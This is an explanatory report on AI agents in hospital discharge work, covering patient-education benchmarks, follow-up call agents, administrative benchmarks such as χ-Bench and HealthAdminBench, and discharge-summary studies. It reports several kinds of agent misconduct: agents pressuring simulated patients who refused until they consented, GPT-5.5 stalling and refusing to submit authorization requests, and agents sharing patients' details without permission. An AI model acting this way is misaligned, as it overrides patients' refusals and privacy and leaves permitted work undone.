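The benchmark has 320 cases drawn from MIMIC-IV, 20 from each of 16 groups of diagnoses. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays the patient. Each simulated patient has a level of education and health literacy, a more or less reliable memory of past illnesses, and one of five personalities: neutral, conscientious, anxious, distrustful, or inclined to play down problems. A separate model corrects the patient if it slips out of character but does not correct the teacher. Each teacher completed all the cases five times.

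The model Gemma 4 31B graded the conversations. Its topic checklist covers the diagnosis, new medicines, treatment in the hospital, care afterwards, warning signs and follow-up appointments. Main questions have a weight of 1 and sub-questions 0.5. The score is the total weight of the questions the teacher covered divided by the total weight of those that applied. A teacher who covers a main question but neither of its two sub-questions scores 1 out of 2, or 0.5.

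For the comprehension score, the simulated patient answers six open questions after the conversation, and each answer is scored 1, 0.5 or 0. The researchers first remove the diagnosis and treatments from the patient's instructions, so that correct answers have to come from the teaching.

| Model | Topics covered | Simulated comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 | 0.67 |
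| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| MedGemma-27b | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| MedGemma-4b | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The score of 0.72 understates the best that AI could do in late 2026, because newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5 and the test included no Claude or Gemini model. The topic scores are also somewhat too low. One question is whether the teacher discussed the procedures performed in the hospital, and teachers lose credit on it even when the patient had no procedures. The questions about care after discharge have similar wording, and teachers rarely got credit for them.

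The simulated patient's personality affected comprehension more than it affected topic coverage. Every model did worst with distrustful patients and second worst with anxious ones. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones, often because the simulated patient could not restate its diagnosis. Real clinicians have trouble with such patients too, but the simulated patient stays in character while it answers the questions, so some of the drop may come from its acting out distrust rather than from bad teaching.

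Outright errors were rare. The grader classed about one in 10,000 of GPT-5.5's claims as unsafe advice. MedGemma-4b, a much smaller model, gave wrong instructions in about 2% of its claims, which would be roughly one in a 50-claim conversation with a patient. Error rates can therefore look much lower per claim than per document. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* reports that up to 18% of the discharge materials from earlier models contained potentially harmful inaccuracies.

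Physicians who checked samples of the grading agreed with the grader less than they agreed with each other. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the topic checklist scored 0.60 between the grader and physicians and 0.69 between physicians. For comprehension, the figures on a weighted version of the scale were 0.62 and 0.82. The grader also marked claims as harmful more often than physicians did, so the true error rates may be lower than reported.

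*Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center* cites meta-analyses in which 47% of emergency patients correctly recalled spoken discharge advice and 58% recalled written advice. In the benchmark by Jang and colleagues, the simulated patient has the whole conversation in front of it when it answers, while a real patient has to remember the advice at home. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 teaches better than a nurse. The benchmark also excludes patients with psychiatric or cognitive conditions, who may need the most help. Jang and colleagues present it as a screening step before tests with people.

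The first tests with human readers have used discharge letters. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* tested 341 adults recruited online, who were not patients being discharged. Their median comprehension score was 4 with a letter by GPT-4 and 2 with a conventional one.

### Evidence from real discharges

No prospective study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an agent that finds a nursing-home place, arranges home equipment or reconciles medicines for patients leaving the hospital. A few such studies have tested automated follow-up after discharge. Most of the other evidence comes from companies and the hospitals that buy from them.

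*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) graded the evidence for 29 medical agents. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and the other nine had only early tests, such as simulations or observational claims. None had a prospective study of its effect on care. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* (Fakha and Boonstra, 2026) found 21 studies, published by May 2025, of any kind of AI used in moves between care settings, including simple rule-based tools. Patient education was among the aspects of transitional care that those tools supported least.

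Basalt Health says its software cut the processing of referrals to post-acute care, such as rehabilitation and nursing facilities, by 86% at two health systems. The figure comes from a funding announcement, *Basalt Health Raises $20M to Scale Post-Acute AI Transition Platform* (Pennic, 2026). Faster paperwork could free hospital beds, but only if a facility has room and accepts the patient.

Follow-up calls have spread further. Universal Health Services (UHS), an American hospital company, makes these calls with a voice agent from Hippocratic AI. According to Universal Health Services (2025), the agent reviews discharge and medication instructions, asks about new or worsening symptoms and answers questions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Breaking the discharge bottleneck* reports that UHS tried the agent at two hospitals, then expanded it to 14 and later to all 29 of its acute care hospitals.

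Mike Nelson, a UHS executive, told Becker's Hospital Review that about 40% of patients answer the agent's call and 30% complete it. Those who complete it have a readmission rate about 5% lower than those who don't. This is weak evidence that the agent reduces readmissions, because patients who finish a call probably differ from those who never answer, some of whom may already be back in the hospital.

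*Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care*, a systematic review, describes a 2016 study of 6,867 patients who received an automated telephone questionnaire with five recorded questions. Among those who answered all five, 5.0% returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 8.4% of those who did not respond. The questionnaire itself is unlikely to have prevented that many readmissions.

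The agent's savings at UHS are also uncertain. Becker's reports savings of hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Nelson said the agent's price was close to the roughly $375,000 that staff calls had cost at 14 hospitals. He expected a net gain from the expansion to 29 hospitals.

UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh, has a similar program with more human support. *UPMC Expands AI-Native Transitional Care Management Model to 18 Hospitals* (Pennic, 2026) reported in August that 10 hospitals were using it and that eight more would start in September. The agents contact every enrolled patient within 48 hours of discharge, ask about symptoms and pass worrying cases to care coordinators. This description doesn't show how many patients enroll, and the contacts may include calls that no one answers.

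Randomized trials give better evidence, but so far they have tested simpler tools or smaller questions. In *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, Ba, Yuan and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,100 patients leaving a Beijing hospital to usual care or to an app with automated calls. Despite its name, the system was scripted automation. The app compared patients' readings with fixed thresholds and sent reminders, short lessons or advice to see a doctor.

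After three months, LDL cholesterol was slightly lower in the app group than under usual care, by 3.2 mg/dL (95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 6.2). Blood pressure was on target for 45% of the app group and 35% of the usual-care group, mainly because control worsened in the usual-care group. The groups did not differ significantly in medication adherence or in deaths and serious heart problems, which affected 14 patients in the app group and 12 under usual care.

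Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, ran a randomized trial of calls more like those UHS and UPMC use. They designed it to test whether the calls were feasible after discharge, not whether they keep patients out of the hospital. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* notes that little research exists on conversational AI that telephones patients.

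More contact after discharge doesn't always help. In June 2026 the University of Pittsburgh announced results from a UPMC trial comparing four kinds of remote monitoring with usual care after hospital stays for sepsis or lower respiratory infections. None of the four reduced readmissions more than usual care did. The monitoring programs weren't AI agents, but the trial shows that UPMC can run the kind of comparison its new calling program needs.

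## How do agents handle scheduling, authorization and follow-up?

Agents already book routine appointments for hospitals, usually under rules the hospitals wrote. They have done harder administrative work, such as getting an insurer to pay for a scan, mostly in simulations. The best agents of 2026 completed between 28% and 53% of these simulated cases correctly, depending on the test.

### Why this work is hard to plan

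The invented heart-failure patient from earlier needs a clinic visit, but clerks and other patients are booking from the same calendar, so a slot that was free when the agent looked may be gone when it tries to book. Her insurer must approve her oxygen, and the documents required depend on her plan. The supplier, the insurer and the patient all have to reply, sometimes days later, and any reply can change what the agent should do next.

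An agent can delete a bad draft of an authorization request but often can't recall the request after submitting it. If the request is incomplete, the insurer may deny it, and someone then has to file an appeal, which has its own forms and deadline. A good agent therefore has to hold back requests that aren't ready to send.

### A simulated hospital and insurer

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, May 2026), from a team led by the company Actava AI, is the most detailed test of this work. It gave agents 75 cases in a simulator of 20 healthcare apps, which the agents operated through 87 tools. The agents also had a handbook of 1,290 documents covering procedures, the apps, and medical and insurance policies.

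The cases cover three jobs, with 25 cases for each. In prior authorization, the agent works for the hospital. It gathers evidence, submits the request and deals with the insurer's response. In utilization management, it works for the insurer and decides whether to approve a request. In care management, it plays a nurse who phones a high-risk patient, asks whether they want to join a support program, assesses their needs and writes a care plan.

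In one authorization case, a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer needs a PET/CT scan. The insurer requires four documents. The pathology report is in the hospital's files, but nobody has attached it to the request, and the doctor hasn't yet written a statement of how the scan would change his treatment. The agent has to attach the report, ask the doctor for the statement and resubmit the request.

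Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and harness, giving each one three attempts at every case. An attempt passed only if it met both fixed checks of the simulator's records and a language model's review. Of the 6,750 attempts, 864 passed.

The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. It completed 28.0% of cases in a single attempt and 18.7%, or 14 cases, in all three attempts. Ten of those 14 were insurers' reviews, and only three were requests from a hospital, so the overall score overstates how well the agent handles a hospital's work.

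| Job | Best score, single attempt | Best score, all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization (hospital) | 29.3% (GPT-5.5) | 20.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Utilization management (insurer) | 41.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Care management | 32.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 8.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| All 75 cases | 28.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 18.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The cases are hard but solvable. One healthcare worker, who had no part in building the test, attempted 15 of them and completed 13, including all five authorization requests. Two of those five had missing documents, like the lung cancer case. Agents passed only 1.6% of their attempts at cases with missing documents. One person attempting 15 cases is a small sample, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

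Opus 4.6's lead is less secure. The judge was another Claude model, Opus 4.7. When Chen and colleagues had GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer, regrade the attempts, Opus 4.6's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%. This ranking is therefore not a reliable basis for a hospital to choose between the two.

Agents opened only 29% of the handbook policies that the correct solution relied on. Combinations that opened more of them tended to pass more cases, with a correlation of 0.77. But more reading material didn't always help. When Chen and colleagues removed either the procedures or the medical library, GPT-5.5 tended to keep checking its authorization requests and then refuse to submit them. With both removed, it submitted requests more readily and did slightly better than with only one removed.

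Current models would probably score higher, but no χ-Bench results for models newer than these seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### A full queue and an insurer that answers back

Hospital staff rarely have only one case to handle, so Chen and colleagues gave two agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, all 25 cases of a job in a single session. Their average score fell from 22.7% on single cases to 3.8%. The paper reports the 3.8% next to the best agent's 28.0%, but that agent was not tested this way, so the fair comparison is with 22.7%.

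| Job | GPT-5.5, one case at a time | GPT-5.5, queue | Opus 4.7, one case at a time | Opus 4.7, queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 29.3% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Utilization management | 32.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Care management | 1.3% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 2.7% |

In the sessions that the researchers inspected, the agents had a median of 21 cases open at the same time, many of them partly worked on but with no final action taken. Neither agent submitted an authorization request, so the 8% that each scored presumably came from cases in which the right outcome was not to submit one.

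GPT-5.5 filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and had to condense its record of the authorization session four to six times. Opus 4.7 never filled its window but finished about as few cases, so running out of context doesn't explain the result.

A hospital could avoid much of this by having its harness start a new session for each case. That wouldn't help where the cases depend on one another, for instance when two patients need the same infusion chair on Thursday morning.

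In another test, one copy of GPT-5.5 submitted requests for the hospital and another reviewed them for the insurer. The hospital's agent had passed 30.4% of the 23 cases on its own, but no case passed when the insurer's agent was added.

Part of that fall is expected because a case now passed only if both agents met every requirement. GPT-5.5 had passed 32% of the insurer's cases on its own. If the two agents failed independently, both would succeed in about 10% of cases, or roughly two of the 23, so zero is not far below the expected number.

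The way the 23 cases failed is more worrying. In 18 of them, the insurer's side never finished the physician's decision. Two requests were never sent, and five cases failed the final grading. These counts add up to 25, so they must overlap or contain an error. Five cases needed a peer-to-peer review, a conversation in which the patient's doctor explains to a doctor at the insurer why the request should be approved, but neither agent asked for one. If hospitals and insurers both automate this work, patients could be left waiting because both agents have stopped working on a request.

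### What went wrong in the failed attempts

Chen and colleagues sorted all 5,886 failed attempts by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Had the relevant facts but made the wrong clinical or procedural judgment | 35.4% |
| Left out a required step, such as submitting | 23.3% |
| Ran out of time, looped, gave up or refused to act | 15.6% |
| Misread the text of a policy | 13.2% |
| Made faulty tool calls | 10.7% |
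| Crash outside the agent's control | 1.0% |
| Stated something with no support in the record | 0.8% |

These shares match the underlying counts, but the distinction between a wrong judgment and a misread policy is imprecise, because software sorted the failures partly by searching for words such as "policy" and "wording" in summaries written by a language model. It is safer to combine the two categories and say that about half of the failures came from misunderstanding or misapplying the rules.

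Some of the more detailed results contradict the text around them. For example, Chen and colleagues call the insurer's cases that start at a peer-to-peer review the hardest, but agents passed about 55% of them, a higher rate than for any other starting point.

Many failures were mundane. In a request for shoulder surgery, Grok 4.3 gathered the evidence and found every answer it needed for the insurer's form, but left the form blank. When the software reported that 16 required fields were missing, the agent stopped and listed recommended next steps.

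### Patients who say no

In 15 of the 25 care-management cases, the simulated patient begins by refusing to join the program. Chen and colleagues found 337 failed attempts in which the agent kept reworking the offer until the patient said yes, which they call "illegitimate consent." These attempts make up 5.7% of all failures and 16% of those in care management.

One such patient, who has kidney failure and diabetes, told the agent, GPT-5.4, that he was doing fine with his routine and that every program adds paperwork. GPT-5.4 offered a narrower program, then a different schedule, then to walk him through the consent process. He eventually agreed, and the agent recorded his consent, so anyone who read only the record would take him for a willing participant.

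Under the handbook, a clear refusal is final once the agent has briefly clarified the facts. The agent should then close the case and explain how the patient can come back. But under the grading rules, a closed case is a failure, and an agent passes only if the patient enrolls without pressure. An agent that followed the handbook exactly would therefore fail all 15 cases.

The grading has some merit. Opus 4.6 won over one reluctant patient by explaining the limits of the program and assuring her that it wouldn't contact her daughter. She then said she was taking her blood thinner only every other day because of its cost, which her care team needed to know. A good nurse might have had the same conversation. But some patients mean it when they say no, and because the test never rewards accepting a refusal, it can't show which agents would accept one. Training an agent to raise this score could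 make it more persistent with patients who refuse.

The flaw hardly affects the overall result. Without the care-management cases, the best single-attempt score would be 30.7%, by GPT-5.5, instead of 28.0%.

### Working through screens

χ-Bench gives agents a tool for each action, but many insurers' websites offer no such connection, so staff click through the pages and retype what they find in the chart. Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAdminBench*, tested whether agents could do the same. After more than 100 hours of watching hospital staff, the team built four simulated websites: an EHR, two insurers' portals and a fax service.

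The test has 135 tasks. Sixty involve prior authorization, 60 involve denied claims and appeals, and 15 involve orders for home medical equipment. The tasks are divided into 1,698 smaller checks, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every check for that task.

In one equipment task, a fictional patient needs a feeding pump. Her insurer requires a doctor's evaluation from the previous six months, and the one on file is older. The agent has to write a note explaining the problem and leave the order open rather than fax it.

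The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's tool for operating computers, completed 36.3% of tasks in April 2026 and passed 78.4% of the individual checks. GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's equivalent passed the most checks, 82.8%, but completed only 26.7% of tasks. The gap between checks passed and tasks completed was 42 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and 56 for GPT-5.4. In Stanford Medicine's *The 1 trillion problem AI still can't yet solve* (2026), Nigam Shah, one of the researchers, described "almost a 50% drop" from 82.8% to 36.3%, but this compares GPT-5.4's check rate with Opus 4.6's task completion rate.

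Bedi and colleagues describe three common problems. When agents reached an insurer's portal and needed something else from the chart, they rarely went back for it. They avoided downloading and uploading files, although most requests need attachments. They also lost details from earlier pages because they hadn't used the notes they could keep.

In the researchers' own harness, Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of tasks when it worked from screenshots and 51.9% when the harness instead supplied a machine-readable label for every button and field. Real portals seldom provide such clean labels, so a hospital might gain more from persuading an insurer to add them, or to offer a direct connection, than from using a better model.

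Newer results are only roughly comparable with those from the original test. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a table of results last updated in June, lists Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 51.9% each. Anthropic ran these tests on its own version of the benchmark, with written guidance for each portal and one attempt per model, and Opus 4.8 graded part of the work. In the same set-up, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2%, well above Opus 4.6's 36.3% in the original test, so much of the apparent progress may come from the set-up.

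Steel.dev also notes that agents exceed 90% when they receive step-by-step instructions for each task. Bedi and colleagues wrote those instructions only to check that the tasks were possible, and left the results out of their scores. The results are still useful to hospitals because they suggest that these agents have more trouble working out the steps than following them.

Training can supply some of that missing knowledge. After training on 100 of the tasks, Qwen 3.5, an open model, completed 40% of the remaining 35, up from 17%. But those 35 tasks used the same four websites as the training tasks, and the simulation left out the security codes and session timeouts that interrupt staff every day. *Screen2Bench* (November 2026), a paper on building such tests from screen recordings, argues that preset environments cannot represent the variety of real hospitals' screens and workflows.

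### Agents that answer the hospital's phone

The scheduling agents already in use handle easier tasks than the simulated ones. Amazon made its appointment agent for hospitals generally available in November 2026, as Pennic (2026) reported in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*. Callers verify their identity once against the EHR, and the agent can then book appointments, check insurance, take refill requests and reset passwords in the same conversation. It can also resume an unfinished task on a later call.

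The health system's own decision trees determine which type of visit a patient needs and which clinicians are suitable. These trees are scripted automation, and the agent has to follow them. The language model handles the conversation, and fixed rules limit what it can book. This division is sensible because callers phrase their requests in many different ways, while a clinic's booking rules change slowly.

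According to Amazon's announcement, about 60% of calls to health systems are routine inquiries. This figure indicates how much work the agent might take on, but it doesn't measure how well the agent does that work.

MUSC Health, an academic health system in South Carolina, has used a voice agent called Emily since 2024. Emily runs on software from SoundHound AI and connects to Epic's scheduling and pharmacy functions. *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy* (Pennic, 2026) reports more than 2.2 million calls in total, but describes them as "successful" in one place and "processed" in another. The number of successful calls could be much lower than the number processed, which would include calls where the patient hung up in frustration.

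Neither account reports how many callers got the right appointment, how many had to call again, or whether patients now see a doctor sooner. Ochsner's count of rescheduled appointments doesn't measure any of these either. A hospital could find out fairly easily by sending a random share of calls to the agent and the rest to staff, then comparing the bookings a month later.

### Agents that work for patients

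Nabile Safdar, Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, expects patients to use their own AI agents to schedule appointments. He believes health systems must either block these agents or build agents themselves (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

In November 2026, *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), from the company Baba, tested newer models on this kind of work, using interactive simulations based on 47 real cases from patient advocates. In one, a patient needs a new walker, and the agent has to find out which insurance plan pays, get a prescription and order from a supplier. It must also have the patient's permission for each step that requires it. Fixed code checks every action as it happens, so scoring doesn't depend on a language model.

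Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, the highest rate of the 14 models tested. But it followed all the rules in only 52.5% of runs, the same as Grok 4.6. The test has 47 cases, too few to reliably distinguish the top six models.

Across all models, agents broke a rule in 28% of the runs that got the patient what they needed. Most permission failures involved the patient's consent, and the most common was exchanging the patient's information without it. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter let Opus 5 contact his primary care office. The agent later booked him an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing the consent he had given for the primary care office.

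The agents had guidance on consent and opened it in 76% of runs. Permission failures occurred in 29% of the runs in which an agent had read the guidance and in 39% of the others, so an instruction to respect consent is not enough to prevent these failures. A hospital that receives a request from a patient's agent would be wise to confirm the permission with the patient before releasing any records.

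When Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a route known to work, Gemini 3.7 Flash went from passing 29.8% of runs to 91.5%, and Muse Spark 1.2 from 44.0% to 97.2%. Together with the results on step-by-step instructions in the HealthAdminBench tasks, this suggests that hospitals should write down the routes experienced staff already know, such as what each large insurer requires for a home oxygen request.

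Patient-side agents could do the most good for people who now don't contest an insurer's denial. Vasudevan and colleagues cite research in which patients from households earning less than $50,000 were among the least likely to contest one. The cost of running the model needn't be a barrier, since a run in the simulation cost about $5.46 with Opus 5 and well under a dollar with cheaper models. But patients still have to know such an agent exists, trust it with their medical records and be able to use it.

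### When agents compete for the same appointments

No published study seems to have measured what happens when many agents try to book the same appointments, but some problems are predictable from how booking works.

In the simplest conflict, two agents find that Tuesday at 10 a.m. is free and both try to book it. Scheduling software can prevent a double booking by checking the slot again at the moment of booking and rejecting the second request. The agent whose request was rejected then has to plan again. If it has already arranged a ride and a blood test around the 10 a.m. visit, it must cancel those too, or a driver will arrive for a trip the patient is no longer taking.

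Hoarding appointments could be a worse problem. An agent told to get the earliest possible visit might reserve slots at five clinics while it waits for the insurer to respond, then cancel four. Few patients are willing to make that many phone calls, but an agent could do this in minutes for every patient it serves. Slots released too late for anyone else to book would go unused.

Speed also changes who gets a canceled appointment. Suppose 100 patients are waiting for a specialist and ten slots open up each week. Twenty have agents that check the calendar every minute, while the other 80 call when they can. If each slot goes to whoever asks first, those 20 could get all ten. A random draw would give them two on average. The people who lose out would probably be older, poorer or less comfortable in English, and some may be sicker. A patient's agent can't check for that, because it has no access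 to other patients' charts.

A hospital's own agents can create a similar bias if they offer canceled slots by phone or text and book the first person to reply, because patients who miss the message would never hear about the slot. When Universal Health Services' follow-up agent called patients, most did not answer.

Hospitals can limit these problems by using fixed code, rather than agents, to allocate scarce appointments. The code could offer each canceled appointment to the patient with the greatest clinical need, allow each patient only one reservation per referral, and cancel reservations that nobody confirms within a day. It could also set aside some appointments for people who call. Blocking patients' agents would protect those callers, but it would take help away from patients too ill to spend an hour on hold.

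## How safe are the records that agents write?

By most ratings, summaries that language models draft from hospital notes are about as good as those doctors write, but they tend to leave more out. Doctors who reviewed the drafts judged few of the errors dangerous. Those judgments depend on a doctor reading the draft before anyone relies on it. An error can do more harm when other software uses the note as a list of tasks to carry out.

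Most of the research concerns the discharge summary, which tells a patient's next clinicians what happened in the hospital. Its narrative part, the hospital course, takes the most work because the writer has to piece it together from many notes.

### From notes to a draft

The simplest method gives a language model all the notes at once and asks for a summary. MedAgentBrief, a system built at Stanford, works in steps instead, as Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe:

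1. The model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note.
2. It goes through the other progress notes in order of date, adds what matters from each, and tags every new statement with its source.
3. It checks the result for claims that the notes don't support.
4. The software turns the tags into citations that a doctor can follow back to the notes.

To test this, senior doctors picked the three facts they considered most important for each of 30 past patients, all of which the patient's summary had to contain. GPT-4o included 48% of those facts with a single prompt and 65% with the MedAgentBrief steps, which still left out about a third. Newer models did better than GPT-4o in the same test.

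A jury of ten language models scored the summaries by majority vote. Its agreement with a panel of seven physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The jury checked only for the chosen facts, so a summary could get a perfect score and still omit other facts.

### How drafts go wrong

Omissions are the most common error, and some make the rest of the summary misleading. In one Stanford test case, a patient had switched from the blood thinner fondaparinux to another, apixaban. The draft described only the start of apixaban, so the next doctor wouldn't know about the earlier drug or why the patient had stopped taking it.

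Reported rates of hallucination, or invented content, vary widely. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reported 12% for a newer tool built into the EHR, and doctors in Stanford's later pilot reported 2%. Part of the difference is probably due to better models, and part to how carefully reviewers compared the drafts with the charts.

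Drafts can also put true events in the wrong order or on the wrong day. An early version of Epic's tool had to summarize its own summaries because the models of the time could not take in a whole chart. This often scrambled the order of events, according to *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025). Newer models can take in much more text, which removes that cause, but timing came up again in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (September 2026). Surgeons gave 35 of 150 summaries one of the two lowest ratings for correctness, and 26 of those 35 at first seemed to contain errors in counting the days since surgery.

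When a doctor copies an error into the notes, the model repeats it in its draft. Suppose a doctor treating the invented heart-failure patient pastes in a line from last winter saying she has oxygen at home, which is no longer true. The draft then states that she has oxygen and cites the note. A doctor who checks the citation will find that the note matches the draft. MedAgentBrief's third step would also miss the error, because it compares the summary only with the notes. A better model can't fix this without another source to check against, such as the oxygen supplier's delivery record.

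### The Stanford pilot

Stanford tried MedAgentBrief on current patients from August 1 to October 11, 2025, in a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital where 11 hospitalists (doctors who specialize in hospital patients) worked. It published the results in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. Every night the system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary for each patient. The doctors received the drafts by secure email and were free to ignore them.

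The researchers call this an agentic workflow, but people had fixed its steps in advance, and only a doctor could add its text to the chart.

The system wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, or about three per stay. Doctors used its text in 219 of the discharges (57%), which is a high rate for a tool that arrived by email. They also gave feedback on 100 drafts:

| Doctors' feedback | Drafts (of 100) |
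|---|---|
| Something left out | 25 |
| Something inaccurate | 20 |
| Something invented | 2 |
| No potential for harm if left unedited | 88 |
| Potential for mild harm | 11 |
| Likely to cause moderate harm | 1 |
| Potential for severe harm | 0 |

(The count of 11 comes from the researchers' own breakdown. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* gives 21, which would bring the total to 110.)

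The one draft in the moderate category correctly stated that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. But it left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators reviewed the case and concluded that the draft posed no risk.

The omissions fell mostly into three groups, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Drafts left out plans for stable chronic conditions, failed to convey that a diagnosis was uncertain, or mentioned an important detail without enough emphasis. The researchers considered these easy to spot on review. Some drafts included details the doctor had missed. April Liang, one of the researchers, described one that highlighted a patient's anemia, which had little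 to do with the hospital stay but mattered to the patient's regular doctors.

Among ten doctors, the average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (P = 0.03), though burnout got worse for two of them. Mental workload scores fell overall from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, a change that could easily be due to chance, and rose for three of the ten.

The doctors thought they were saving much more time than the logs showed. Nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary. Of the seven doctors with earlier data for comparison, five became faster by up to 2.9 minutes, and two became slower by up to 1.5 minutes. The researchers conclude that the tool reduces mental effort rather than saving time. That may be right, but the logs covered only time spent in the discharge summary itself, so they would not include any time doctors saved by not having to reread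 old notes elsewhere in the chart.

The pilot had no comparable group of doctors working without the tool over the same weeks, so anything else that changed between spring and fall, such as the number of patients, could have affected burnout. Ten doctors are also too few to show how others would respond, and patients on this unit were less sick than those in many hospitals.

The doctors who used the tool also rated its drafts for harm, and 88 of their 100 ratings came from discharges in which they had used its text. They rated drafts for only 12 of the 165 discharges in which they had not. Doctors may have rejected some of the unused drafts because they were bad, so the true rate of harmful drafts could be higher. Even without that bias, finding no severe cases among 100 drafts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The ratings are also opinions about what might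 happen, not records of what happened to patients.

MedAgentBrief stayed in use for six months after the pilot. Stanford turned it off in April 2026 to switch to a similar tool from its EHR vendor. The pilot's safety results may not apply to the replacement, which may use a different model, notes and instructions. The researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate such vendor tools.

### Beside the doctors' own summaries

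The Stanford pilot did not compare the drafts with summaries that doctors wrote, which also have plenty of errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two for 100 past stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Each stay had two narratives, one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the notes and the doctor's original from the chart. Twenty-two physicians reviewed the pairs without knowing which was which.

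| Average per narrative | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Inventions | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |

Both average harm scores are below 1, the level for mild distress or inconvenience. The model's average is still more than twice the physicians', and one of its narratives scored 4, the level for potential permanent harm. None of the physicians' narratives scored that high. A typical error was about equally serious for both (1.35 for the model and 1.34 for physicians), so the model's average is probably higher because it made more errors. Five of its six most serious errors were omissions.

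Some of the physicians' apparent inventions may be true. A doctor who has just spoken to a patient may include a fact in the summary that is in none of the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes will count it as invented.

A larger study had similar results with a product that hospitals can buy. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested unedited drafts from Epic's built-in tool, running on GPT-4o, for 292 stays from one week in April 2025 at a Dutch academic hospital. The drafts and the physicians' summaries had the same median total score, 14 out of 15, but the reviewers rated the drafts as more concise and less complete. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'.

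Mehri and colleagues report that the reviewers found no invented information. This is weak evidence, because the reviewers did not have the patients' full records and could not have told a plausible invention from a fact. The tool also received laboratory results and vital signs only where a note mentioned them, so it had little chance of catching a copied error.

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith et al., JMIR AI, 2026) tested GPT-4 in London on writing both the clinical summary and the plan for the patient's next clinicians. Residents were willing to sign eight of the nine test summaries, five of them only after minor changes. Nine cases are too few to establish how often doctors would refuse to sign, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 43%. The residents also chose the cases from their own patients, and only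 one resident rated each summary.

The London study is more useful for explaining why plans are hard to write. Doctors record what they intend to do but seldom that they have done it, so the model has to guess which tasks are still open. Advice given by phone often never reaches the chart. Specialists' plans sometimes conflict, and the model struggled to combine them. In three of the nine test cases, the notes were insufficient and the reviewing doctor would have had to ask the team that treated the patient, and a stronger model would have the same gaps to fill.

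*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, November 2026) reported a more favorable result, that automated drafts reduced safety risks compared with the incomplete summaries that rushed doctors write. This is plausible, since the fair comparison is with what a tired doctor writes at the end of a shift. But a brief news report does not outweigh the UCSF results.

### After a doctor edits the draft

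Hospitals generally require a doctor to review the draft, so the quality of the edited version matters more than that of the draft. Small and colleagues studied this at NYU Langone Health in New York, with 100 hospital stays from December 2023. They first defined a good hospital course by four qualities, the "4Cs":

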